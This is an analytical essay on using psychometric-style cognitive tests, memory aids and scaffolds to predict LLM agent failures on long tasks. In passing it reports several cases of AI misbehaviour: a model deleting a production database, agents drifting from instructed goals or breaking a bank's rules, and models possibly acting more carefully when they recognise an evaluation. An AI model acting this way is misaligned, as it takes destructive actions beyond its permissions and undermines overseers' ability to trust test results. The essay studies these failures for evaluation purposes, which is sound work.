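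In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended the idea from tests to jobs by comparing supermarket cashiers' best speed with their usual speed. The two correlated only weakly. They argued that people give their maximal performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. These three conditions hold in most ability tests but are absent from most working days.

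Pooled across studies, maximal and typical job performance correlate at about 0.42. If two measures have a joint normal distribution and correlate at r, the chance that the better of two people on one measure is also the better on the other is

chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At 0.42 the chance is 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of this gap may come from how researchers measured it. Sackett later pointed out that a fair comparison of maximal and typical performance needs the same kind of measure for both, taken at the same time and at the same level of detail, with consistent scores for each. Few field studies meet those conditions. Klehe and Latham mention studies that observed maximal performance in an assessment centre and typical performance at work, so the situation changed along with the effort.

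Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, kept the task the same. In their 2007 experiment, 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up prices in two retailers' online catalogues, with quick search blocked. The work was so dull that eight other volunteers left and gave up their reward. Under maximal conditions, the students put in more effort, and their results depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill.

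An ability test should therefore predict people's best work better than their usual work, but how much better seems to depend on the job. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports that mental ability was related to the maximal performance of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, but not to their typical performance. When Klehe and Latham had business students rate their classmates' teamwork, ability predicted both kinds of performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance. In 2013, Toplak, West and Stanovich found a similar gap for executive function, the set of abilities people use to control their attention and actions. Scores on laboratory tests were only weakly related to ratings of everyday behaviour.

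### What ability tests predict about jobs

From 1998, the usual estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. Since 2022, some personnel psychologists have argued for about 0.31. By the formula above, the higher-scoring of two workers would perform better 67% of the time if the correlation were 0.51 and 60% of the time if it were 0.31.

The dispute is mainly about how to correct for range restriction. Employers tend to hire high scorers, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would have been among all the applicants:

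corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If r is 0.25 and U is 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.36.

Values of U generally come from studies that tested applicants before hiring. But about 80% of the studies in the pooled estimates tested current employees, who had nearly always been hired by other means. Critics of the old figure argue that these employees' scores are barely restricted, so the same correction inflates the result. Defenders reply that restriction can matter in those studies too. The critics accept this, but think it is unlikely because the employer would have to hire no more than a tenth of applicants and use a method that correlated with the test at over 0.70.

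The argument is hard to settle because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Language model researchers don't have this problem, since they can run the models an operator would reject.

The new analysis also changed the ranking of tests, with structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples now tending to rank above general measures of ability or personality. *APTBench* found something similar for models, where questions taken from agent runs tracked success at software repair better than general benchmarks did. For an operator, both findings favour testing a short piece of the real job over testing an abstract capacity.

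### Strong effects can rank people poorly

Many cognitive diagnostics descend from experiments that were never meant to rank anyone. The Stroop effect is one of the most dependable findings in psychology, and it replicated in every attempt in a project that repeated experiments across many laboratories. Yet Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found that tasks of this kind are often poor at telling one person from another. They gave students the same tests twice, three weeks apart, and calculated score consistency as

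consistency = B / (B + S + E)

where B is the variance between people, S the variance from general changes between sessions, such as practice, and E the remaining error. Two groups of students took the first four tests below, along with a questionnaire about impulsive behaviour.

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go: responses when the person should have held back | 0.76 | 0.76 |
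| Stroop: slowing when word and colour conflict | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker: slowing when nearby arrows point the other way | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stop-signal: time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Questionnaire: sensation seeking | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The effects replicate so well because people show them to about the same degree. This also makes the consistency low, because a test can't rank people well unless they differ. If B is 100, E is 20 and the sessions don't differ, the consistency is 0.83. If B falls to 20 and E stays the same, it drops to 0.50.

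Subtracting one score from another often gives a less consistent result. The flanker score is a person's reaction time with conflicting arrows minus their reaction time with matching ones. In the first group, these two times had consistencies of 0.66 and 0.74, but the difference between them had a consistency of only 0.40, even though its measurement error was smaller. Someone who is slow in one condition is usually slow in the other, so the subtraction removes much of the variation between people. Some scores for models are also differences, such as the drop in accuracy from matching to conflicting Stroop items.

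With a consistency of 0.5 for a test and 0.7 for an outcome, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as

0.60 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.35

The higher scorer of two would then have the better recorded outcome about 62% of the time, instead of 70%.

Researchers can also run this calculation backwards, estimating the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In Hedge and colleagues' data, this raises the correlation between go/no-go errors and stop-signal times from 0.52 to 0.90. It raises the correlation between slowing in the flanker and Stroop tasks only from 0.14 to 0.25, so noise doesn't explain why those two measures are so weakly related. The corrected figures are useful for theory, but they don't help someone who has to make a choice using the noisy score.

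*On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes poor consistency and weak correlations as a major concern in the field. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that comparing groups instead of individuals doesn't avoid the problem, because noise also shrinks measured group differences. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes design changes that help by encouraging people to process the conflicting information. With these changes, a flanker task and a combined task each measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

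### Consistent scores for models

Models are easier to test repeatedly than people, because a researcher can start every session with an empty context and no effects of practice or tiredness. If one session has a consistency of c, the average of k sessions with independent errors has a consistency of

kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

so four sessions raise 0.5 to 0.8. *CogBattery* reached at least 0.97 on digit span and n-back.

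However, that figure comes from 54 models of very different strength, and the lesson from Hedge and colleagues applies to models too. If a test has a typical error of 2 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the test's consistency is 15²/(15² + 2²), or 0.98. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same test has a consistency of 0.50.

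Making the outcome measure more consistent usually costs more than making the diagnostic more consistent. If one round of agent runs has a consistency of 0.4, averaging four rounds raises it to 0.73. If the diagnostic has a consistency of 0.97, the highest expected correlation between the two then rises from 0.62 to 0.84. Repeating the diagnostic more times would add almost nothing.

### Is a short test a model's best effort?

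The conditions that bring out the best in people apply only loosely to models, which don't get bored or save their energy for later. But a short test still favours the model, because the prompt contains little besides one clearly stated task, and the model can spend all its reasoning on it. At step 400 of a job, the instruction is far back among tool results and abandoned plans, and nothing marks the current step as the one that needs care. In a diagnostic, the model is asked for the latest value of an item, whereas the stockroom agent has to realise that the figure may be out of date before it looks for a newer one.

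Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well on short tests but broke rules in the bank simulation, which looks like a gap between what a model can do and what it does. A reminder, which might help a careless employee, made little difference. None of the seven tests measured whether a model applies a bank's rules during a conversation, so Gemini may have lacked that skill rather than effort.

Short tests also do not always measure the most a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on items in *WMIP* because of a tight token limit, though it could answer all of them with a higher limit. An operator can set a model's reasoning budget directly, whereas an employer can only encourage a person's effort. A forecast is easier to interpret if the diagnostic and the job use the same budget, because otherwise a weak correlation could come from the settings instead of from any difference between tests and work.

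### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how dependably models do things most people find easy. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

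This gap differs from the one between the cashiers' best and usual speeds. All the attempts were explicit tests, so the conditions stayed the same and only the number of answers that had to be right increased. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, all four will be right about 89% of the time. This alone could explain most of the drop, so the result doesn't show that models try less hard on some occasions than on others.

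Kelly and colleagues contrast the strict score with a lenient one, which they call the capability ceiling. It counts a family as solved if the model succeeds at least once in four attempts, and the five best models all reached 100%. But the best of several ordinary attempts isn't the same as an attempt under the best conditions. Klehe and Latham list the same shortcut among the weaknesses of research on people, where some studies treated a person's best ordinary result as their maximal performance.

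The strict score is still more promising as a predictor, because the five leading models range from 80.5% to 92.4% on it but are within about two points of each other on a single try. With 136 families, a gap under roughly 8 points between two models could be due to chance.

It is less clear what the score would predict. Kelly and colleagues used only single-turn tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or scaffold. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for an agent that works from screenshots but hardly at all for one that manages stock through text. The category closest to goal maintenance has 52 prompts, covering strict instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output. To be selected, each seed prompt had to produce at least one error in four attempts from at least one of five models, so 86% does not estimate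 how consistently leading models handle easy questions in general.

### When a model recognises the test

People do their best on tests partly because they usually know they are being tested, and a model may also recognise a test. Psychology textbooks and papers describe card sorting, n-back and the Stroop task in detail, so a model could have learned to recognise these tests and do well on them. It would not have that help when a supplier changes a rule without notice. Training might also teach a model to take more care, or follow rules more strictly, when a prompt resembles an evaluation.

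Recognition doesn't affect a ranking if it raises every model's score by the same amount. But suppose the gain differs between models, is unrelated to their ability, and has half the variance of ability. The test score then correlates with ability at 1/√1.5, or 0.82, so if ability correlates with the outcome at 0.60, the score correlates with it at only 0.49. Neither repeating the test nor applying the correction for noise will reveal the problem, because each model gets much the same gain every time and its scores can stay consistent.

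Most agent benchmarks are simulations, so a model's recognition that it is being tested can distort the outcome measure as well. In the trading experiments by Arike and colleagues, a model that took the clients' complaints for part of a test might have kept to its goal more firmly than it would in a real fund. If the same models recognise both the diagnostic and the simulated job as tests, the two sets of scores could correlate more strongly with each other than either does with performance in real work. A high correlation between them would then give an operator false confidence.

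Researchers could check this by hiding the test items in ordinary-looking work. For example, they could present the updates in an interference test as stock records instead of lists of artists and tools, and ask for the current value when the next order depends on it. A lower score on the disguised version wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the original as a test, since records may be harder to read. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the records the same and change only whether the prompt announces a test.

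### Asking the model instead

Psychologists often measure typical behaviour with questionnaires. In Hedge and colleagues' study, the questionnaire about impulsive behaviour generally gave more consistent scores than the laboratory tasks. Asking a model how it usually behaves would be easy, but the answer may contain little information about that model.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this with models that take images as well as text. Each model saw two examples of a kind of visual question and forecast how many of 100 new ones it would answer correctly. When two kinds of question were compared, the model's forecasts identified the harder kind in 52% of pairs, which is about chance. With other examples, the figure was between 58% and 68%. The average accuracy of the other models was a much better predictor, identifying the harder kind in 94% of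 pairs.

The forecasts also barely varied with the model's own results. The average was about 84% whether the model had answered the example questions correctly twice, once or not at all. Some models, mainly three from Mistral, forecast 0% for many kinds of question, often adding that they could not process images.

These forecasts were about visual questions, and models' reports about their conduct during a job may be better. In the trading task, GPT-4o mini's descriptions of its goal usually matched its drift. But it gave them after the behaviour, with the whole run in its context, so an operator could use them to detect drift but not to forecast it.

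### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The human figures don't provide a starting estimate for models. The correlation of 0.31 between ability and job performance comes from people in many occupations, and its size depends on how much they differ in ability, motivation and circumstances. Models differ in size, training and reasoning settings, and an operator can quickly change their scaffold. *CogBattery* also found that the categories psychologists use for human abilities did little to explain which of the models' scores were correlated. A well-established link between test scores and conduct in people may therefore be absent in models, and models may have links not found in people.

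The gap between performance on tests and performance at work also has different causes in people and models. In people, much of it comes from motivation, which is why a supervisor's presence can narrow it. In models, it more likely comes from the accumulated context, including the agent's own mistakes, and from the lack of a cue that a particular step matters. Telling a model to try harder doesn't directly address either cause.

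Researchers can study these causes far more directly in models than in people, because they can copy an agent in the middle of a task and test the copies under different conditions. For example, they can save an agent's context at step 400, insert a few diagnostic items, and give the same items to the same model in an empty context. A lower score at step 400 would have to come from the context, because the model is the same. If models that score alike in an empty context score differently at step 400, the short test doesn't detect a difference that could matter in ordinary work.

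## Do external memory and scaffolding cut the link between model limits and agent failures?

A scaffold can keep notes, fetch old facts, shorten the history, hand part of the job to a fresh run of the model, or reject a bad action before it takes effect. An agent at step 400 therefore does not have to work from 400 steps of raw history. If the stockroom agent can look up the current stock in a database, it may no longer matter how well the model picks out the latest of many stock figures in its history. An interference score would then predict little about the agent, even if it measured the model perfectly.

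### What each aid takes over

The simplest aid is a file of notes. The agent calls a tool to write a note, and the scaffold saves it outside the context window. Either the scaffold adds the notes to every later prompt, or the agent opens the file when it needs them. The model then doesn't have to find a fact in a long history, but the agent has to decide what to write down and correct the note when the fact changes. If the stockroom agent writes "60 cases" at step 40 and never updates it, the old figure will be easier to find at step 300 than the new one.

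A retrieval system can hold far more text than a prompt. It typically splits the text into entries and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. When the agent sends a query, the system returns the k entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This relieves the limit on context length, but the agent still has to send a query when it needs information, and the entries it gets back may conflict. "The warehouse holds 60 cases" and "the warehouse holds 12 cases" are about equally close to a question about stock, so similarity alone can't show which is current.

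When the context window is nearly full, many scaffolds have a model replace the older messages with a summary. A good summary leaves out overwritten values and earlier mistakes, so it should reduce both interference and self-conditioning. But the model has to guess what later steps will need, and a mistake in the summary is hard to catch once the messages that would reveal it are gone.

With fresh contexts, a main agent gives a subtask to a new run of the model and then reads the result. The new run sees only its instructions, so it has no old errors to copy and its goal is recent. But the main agent has to pass on everything that the subtask depends on. If it leaves out a ban on changing the payments tables, for example, the new run may change them.

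Automatic checks are ordinary programs that inspect an action or its result, for example by running tests on new code. They can catch errors that the model doesn't notice, but someone has to write the rule in advance. Unless a check blocks the action, it also relies on the agent to respond to the problem it reports. If the Replit assistant had lacked permission to delete the production database, it could not have done so even if it lost track of an instruction.

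### How much of the link an aid can remove

Some people expect aids like these to make a model's own limits irrelevant, much as a calculator makes mental arithmetic irrelevant. Others think that the aids only move the limit, so that agents fail at managing the aid instead. It is also possible that the same aid helps some models and burdens others. Suppose an agent repeatedly needs to know the current state of something. Let a be the share of times it uses the aid, f its error rate when it relies on the history, and g its error rate when it uses the aid:

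error rate = (1 − a)f + ag

Two models might have f values of 10% and 2%. If both use the aid for 90% of lookups and err on 1% of those, their overall error rates are 1.9% and 1.1%. The aid reduces the gap between them from 8 percentage points to 0.8. But over 100 independent lookups, their chances of making no error are 15% and 33%, so a test of f would still identify the better agent.

An aid removes the link completely only if agents always use it and use it equally well. If g is 0.5% for the first model and 3% for the second, the first becomes the better agent, with an error rate of 1.45% against 2.9%. A test that measures f would then rank the two models in the wrong order.

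### A notepad with little to add

In the 396-task study by Khanal and colleagues, the agent added notes to its notepad by calling a tool, and the scaffold repeated all of them in the system prompt on every turn. These are the average partial-credit scores on tasks that take people at least 30 minutes:

| Model | Without notepad | With notepad |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
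| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, but the division is somewhat arbitrary. They treat a fall of 0.03 as harm for GLM-4.5 Air but as neutral for DeepSeek V3, and they give no error bars for the comparison. The falls for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3.2 are still too large to dismiss as noise, since each average covers nearly 600 runs.

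The notepad added little information because the full history of each run, at most 70 steps, stayed in the context, and the notes mostly repeated it. Writing a note also used up a step, and the model had to reread every note on each turn. Each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens. If that limit covers all the prompts in a run together, 500 tokens of notes in each of 50 prompts would use about a fifth of it. Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to this kind of overhead, but they did not vary the limits to test that explanation.

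The notepad also hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.96, so a test that predicted performance without the notepad would have predicted performance with it almost as well. This is only weak evidence that model differences persist when models get useful aids, because the notepad relieved no limit that mattered in these tasks. NeuroCognition's automatic notes, which an accurate program wrote for the model, seemed to help the weakest models most.

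Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. They did not test this, and the arithmetic doesn't support it. An agent that completes each part of a four-part task 92.9% of the time completes all four only 74% of the time.

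Splitting a task works much better if a check detects the failed parts so the agent can retry them. With a perfect check and one retry per part, the figure rises to 98%. If the check detects only half the failures, it is 86%. Both figures assume that a retry is independent of the first attempt, which is optimistic because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In this calculation, the benefit comes from the check, and the fresh context adds nothing unless it also makes the agent more accurate.

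### When the facts are only in the store

Memory looks far more valuable in Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. GPT-4.1 answered 87 questions about earlier conversations, with different kinds of access to what people had said in them:

| What GPT-4.1 received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 3% |
| The full conversations | 22% |
| A summary of the memory store | 59% |
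| Entries found through a graph of shared words and topics | 76% |
| Entries found by similarity search | 78% |
| Entries rewritten as short lessons | 79% |

The 3% is unsurprising, because even an excellent model can't know what someone said in a conversation it has never seen. The notepad in the 396-task study gave agents a second copy of information they already had, while this store provided the only copy. That difference is enough to explain why the notepad was useless and the store was essential. Most of the gain over having no memory comes from access to information, so the gain doesn't show that memory makes up for a weak model.

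The comparison with the full conversations is more relevant, since the facts were available in both cases. It seems to show that retrieval spares the model a search it does badly, but the store also made the task easier in other ways. When Srivastava built it, GPT-5 first rewrote the evidence as self-contained statements and replaced phrases such as "last week" with explicit dates. More than half of the questions were about time, so this preparation had already done much of the reasoning about dates that they required. The search was also easy, because it returned three entries from a store that held fewer than six on average. The short lessons had a further advantage, because they relied on labels showing which entries were useful.

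For 54 of the 87 questions, the store also contained a plausible but false entry. The published rates imply that similarity search retrieved 53 of these. GPT-4.1 still answered 68 questions correctly, so it must have been right on at least 34 of the 53 where it saw the false entry. The search found the relevant facts, but the model then had to choose between true and false entries. It did not have that task before, which supports the view that an aid moves the limit.

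### The same memory with different models

A study of one model can't show whether memory narrows the differences between models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, compared 11 kinds of memory on three open models and kept the rest of the scaffold fixed. Two of their benchmarks test action or programming. ALFWorld has 134 simulated household tasks, and BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 programming tasks. The stores held records of earlier attempts at other tasks, so they tested whether agents could reuse experience and not whether they could track the state of the current job. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the conditions:

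| Memory | Household: Qwen3-8B | Household: Qwen3-32B | Household: Gemma 4 26B | Programming: Qwen3-8B | Programming: Qwen3-32B | Programming: Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 22.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Similarity search | 5.2 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Graph of linked facts | 9.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.9 |
| Strategies distilled from past runs | 7.5 | 32.1 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 16.9 |

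On the programming tasks, the graph narrowed the gap between the two Qwen models from 9.5 percentage points to 0.7, as one would expect if an aid made a model's limits irrelevant. On the household tasks, however, Qwen3-32B did better with its worst memory system than either of the other models did with its best.

The graph also seemed to help Qwen3-8B and hurt Gemma on the household tasks, but Gemma's loss was only about four tasks. Huang and colleagues treat most of these differences as descriptive because they fall within the margin of error. The clearest difference on the household tasks was for Qwen3-32B, which succeeded 32.1% of the time with distilled strategies and 21.6% with a keyword search (p = 0.016). The kind of memory can therefore matter even when the model stays the same.

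Retrieving more entries helped only on some tasks. On questions about long conversations, every memory system tested with both one and 20 entries did better with 20. On household tasks, success fell as the number of entries grew. For the distilled strategies, it fell by about seven points between one and five entries. Measurements inside Qwen3-8B showed the model's attention moving from the rest of the prompt to the retrieved text as entries were added, which may explain the difference. This shift helps when the retrieved text contains the answer, but an agent doing household tasks needs to attend to its current surroundings. The evidence is indirect because the household results came from a different model, Qwen3-32B.

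Another of their tests is closer to interference. It gives the model conflicting facts and asks which is current. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were:

| Access to the facts | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Similarity search | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Graph of linked facts | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Similarity search barely helped, probably because an outdated fact resembles the question as closely as a current one does. The graph, which updates linked facts explicitly, did better with two of the models, but the best result was only 0.55.

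When the text grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's score with the full text rose to 0.48. The longer text didn't fit in the context window, so the scaffold kept only the most recent part, which removed many outdated facts. Scaffolding can therefore reduce interference from outdated facts simply by dropping the oldest text. But this would also drop any instruction that the agent received at the start and still has to follow.

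### Separate abilities for models and scaffolds

Memory is only one part of a scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They note that scaffolds strongly affect both accuracy and cost, yet researchers rarely compare them. Before their study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models with the same scaffold.

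Some differences between scaffolds have little to do with relieving a model's limits. Kapoor and colleagues excluded one customer-service scaffold after they found that leaked data had invalidated its results. Instructions can also affect models differently. One benchmark's instructions were not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it was uncertain that it had enough evidence. On Online-Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues used one scaffold that automates a browser and another that works from screenshots, so a model that reads images poorly might do well with only the first. Hardy and colleagues found little agreement between the two scaffolds' model rankings on this benchmark.

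Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, are more optimistic about separating the two. They use item response theory, a method for scoring exams that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. They split an agent's ability into two parts:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + S − D))

where M is the model's ability, S the scaffold's ability and D the task's difficulty. A scaffold worth one unit more than another would raise a 50% chance of success to 73% and a 10% chance to 23%. Because the same S applies to every model, changing the scaffold can never change which of two models is better. If this were true, a test of the bare model would rank agents correctly in any shared scaffold.

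The formula predicted the results of new model-scaffold combinations well, with an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, as long as both the model and the scaffold had appeared elsewhere in the data. Another version gave every combination its own ability, so it could represent a model that suits a particular scaffold. On the two benchmarks with several scaffolds, this version was at most 0.001 better at predicting missing results.

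But this measure is not very sensitive to such effects. A baseline that ignored the agent and used only each task's average success rate already scored 0.852, because much of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. Adding the model's and scaffold's abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger of the two scored 0.937. A measure that barely distinguishes such different ways of combining models and scaffolds could also miss an aid that helps one model and hinders another. Developers may also avoid submitting combinations that work badly.

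The predicted abilities were much less accurate than one would expect from the AUROC. For 30 new combinations, they were off by an average of 0.79 units, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a prediction of 69% or 31%. Testing the new agent on about ten random tasks gave an equally good estimate. Ge and colleagues also warn that the additive formula may stop working as developers train models together with their own scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra's smaller decline on long tasks in OpenAI's own coding scaffold could be an example of this.

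### Card sorting for a whole agent

If a model's score may not carry over to the agent, researchers can give the cognitive test to the agent. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* does this with a version of card sorting. The agent schedules meetings for 90 turns and has three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at any time. The working group can change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65, and the agent finds out only when its calls fail. The score is

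Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

where each s is the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group after one of the changes. An agent with shares of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.4.

The study also tried a simple aid, an added instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure:

| Model | Usual score | Score with added instruction | Turns completed after a change to a new group, without the instruction |
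|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% |

This is the strongest evidence here that the same aid can help some models and not others. GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 started with almost the same score. If the instruction had the same value for every model, as in the formula from Ge and colleagues, it should have raised MiMo's score to about 0.85 too. The models' usual scores would also have poorly predicted which agent did best with the instruction. With only eight runs per model in that condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in the gains is very large.

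The usual score also predicts poorly whether the agent completes its work. GPT-5.5 scored low because it called tools from other groups alongside the ones that worked, but it completed most turns after a change. DeepSeek scored higher but completed fewer, so a researcher who used the score to predict success would have favoured the wrong agent. The score might still be useful in some jobs, since unnecessary calls take time and money.

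Better error messages barely changed the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek in a small follow-up, where failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable. In one of the main runs, DeepSeek tried two scheduling tools, noted that everything had failed, and drafted the email with a time it had found in a time-zone tool. It repeated these steps for the rest of that phase. An automatic check that only reports a failure may therefore do little to help an agent that doesn't change its plan in response.

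To see whether the results depended on the scaffold, the study ran three of the models four times each in a second one. It concludes that each model kept its pattern. GPT-5.5 again rarely left out the working group, while the other two often did after a change to a new group. But the models ranked differently by the share of their calls that went to the working group after that change. DeepSeek fell from first to last of the three, as its share dropped from 0.40 to 0.20, while GPT-5.5's share rose from 0.25 to 0.39. DeepSeek tends to commit to one group early in a run, so its average over four runs is very uncertain. The way a model fails may carry over to a new scaffold better than its score does.

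No agent in the study used added memory or a summarised history, so the results don't show how those aids affect adaptation. The study also didn't compare the agents' scores with the models' scores on ordinary card sorting.

### Having a memory and using it

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose testing how well an agent uses its memory, separately from how good its memory store is. They would insert facts that contradict later information, vary the distance between learning a fact and needing it, and extend a session beyond the context window. To test planning, they would insert different kinds of error into tool outputs and check whether the agent responds differently to each. They expect agents with the same overall success rate to differ on these tests, and those differences to predict how each agent fails in practice. They report no experiments, so this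 is still a hypothesis.

The distinction matters for any fact that the agent can get only from memory:

chance of using the fact = chance of retrieving it × chance of using it once retrieved

In *When Does Memory Help?*, the second factor was only about 55%. A better memory store could not raise it, but a different model might. A test that measures only the agent's final success would not show whether to replace the store or the model.

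### What an operator should test

The evidence supports testing both the model and the agent, for different decisions. Testing a bare model takes few resources, and its scores can help narrow the list of candidate models for several scaffolds at once. But the test has to cover something that the scaffold leaves to the model. If the stockroom software inserts the current count into every order form, an interference score can predict little about the agent's performance. If the agent has to open the stock database itself, it is more useful to test whether it opens the database before ordering. If it works from its own notes, the test should include an outdated note and a newer figure that contradicts it.

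The final choice should rest on tests of the complete agent, because an aid can change which model does best and the additive formula can't represent that. Separate estimates are still useful for deciding which combinations to try first, since ten models and four scaffolds make 40 possible agents. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, such estimates gave a head start equivalent to about ten tasks, and the advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks. An operator who can run 40 real tasks on each finalist therefore gains little from the separate estimates. An operator who later changes the memory system or the instructions needs to test the agent again, even if the model is the same.

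## What study would settle the question?

A decisive study would give the same models a few cognitive diagnostics and a long job, then count the failures each diagnostic should predict. It would also change the suspected causes to see whether the failures change. No published study does all of this. The stockroom job suits such a study because the simulator always has a record of the true stock, so a program can count each kind of error without a human or a language model as judge.

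### Three tests and three failures

Researchers should choose the tests, the failures and the pairings before they collect any data:

| Diagnostic | Matching failure | What the simulator counts |
|---|---|---|
| Interference: give the latest of many values | Using an outdated value | Orders based on a figure that a later record had replaced |
| State tracking: work out where things are after a series of moves | Losing task state | Attempts to pick goods from a shelf they have left, when no single record gives their new place |
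| Goal maintenance: follow an instruction after many turns of other work and some pressure | Goal drift | Orders from a supplier that the original instruction ruled out |

The interference test could be Wang and Sun's stream of updates, with enough keys and values to separate strong models. Models should answer in their own words, because multiple choice can hide their tendency to answer with outdated values. When Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing preferences, it was about equally accurate in both formats, but 82% of its wrong free answers were old preferences, compared with 29% of its wrong multiple-choice answers. Researchers would have to build a new test for goal maintenance, since neither the Stroop test nor card sorting requires a model to hold an instruction for long.

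*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking whether a test's correlations with other measures match those its designers expected. Here, a diagnostic should correlate more with its matching failure than with the other two. The scores that Guo, Xu and colleagues published for 15 models in a simulated bank show why this check matters. They give nine correlations, with the matched pairs on the diagonal:

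| Short test | Tracking state | Keeping to the goal | Recovering from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| MultiChallenge | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Judging its own answers | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

MRCR, the long-context test with several similar requests, is a slightly better predictor than MultiChallenge of whether a model keeps to its goal. It also predicts recovery better than a model's judgement of its own answers does. With 15 models, these small differences could be chance, but nothing in the table suggests that each test predicts its own kind of failure. Differences in general ability would produce much the same pattern.

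Comparing one matched correlation with one unmatched one takes a very large sample. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.3, and the two tests correlate at 0.4, researchers need about 80 models. It is more efficient to combine all nine correlations. Researchers would put every score on a common scale, subtract each model's average over the three tests, and do the same for the three failures. The remaining profile expresses what a model is relatively good or bad at. If the tests and failures are symmetrical in this way, the two profiles correlate at

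profile correlation = (M − U) / √((1 − a)(1 − b))

where M is the average matched correlation, U the average unmatched one, a the average correlation among the tests and b the average correlation among the failures. With M at 0.6, U at 0.3 and both a and b at 0.4, the result is 0.5. Subtracting the averages also removes any advantage that raises all of a model's scores equally. Each model contributes two independent pieces of information to the comparison, so roughly 15 unrelated models would be enough to detect a profile correlation of 0.5.

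The disadvantage is that the profile is noisier than the individual tests. If each test has a score consistency of c and any two tests have a correlation of a, the profile has a consistency of (c − a)/(1 − a). With c at 0.9 and a at 0.7, that is 0.67. Researchers must therefore repeat the tests more often when the tests have more in common.

### Errors that grow with the length of the job

The stockroom job would run for 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 steps. The last 24 steps would always contain the same 24 scored decisions, eight for each kind of failure, so that only the preceding history differs. The outcome measure for each failure is then the slope b in

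log odds of an error = A + b × log₂(length / 100)

where A is the log odds at 100 steps. If a model errs on 5% of decisions at 100 steps and b is 0.5, it errs on 8% at 200 steps and 13% at 400.

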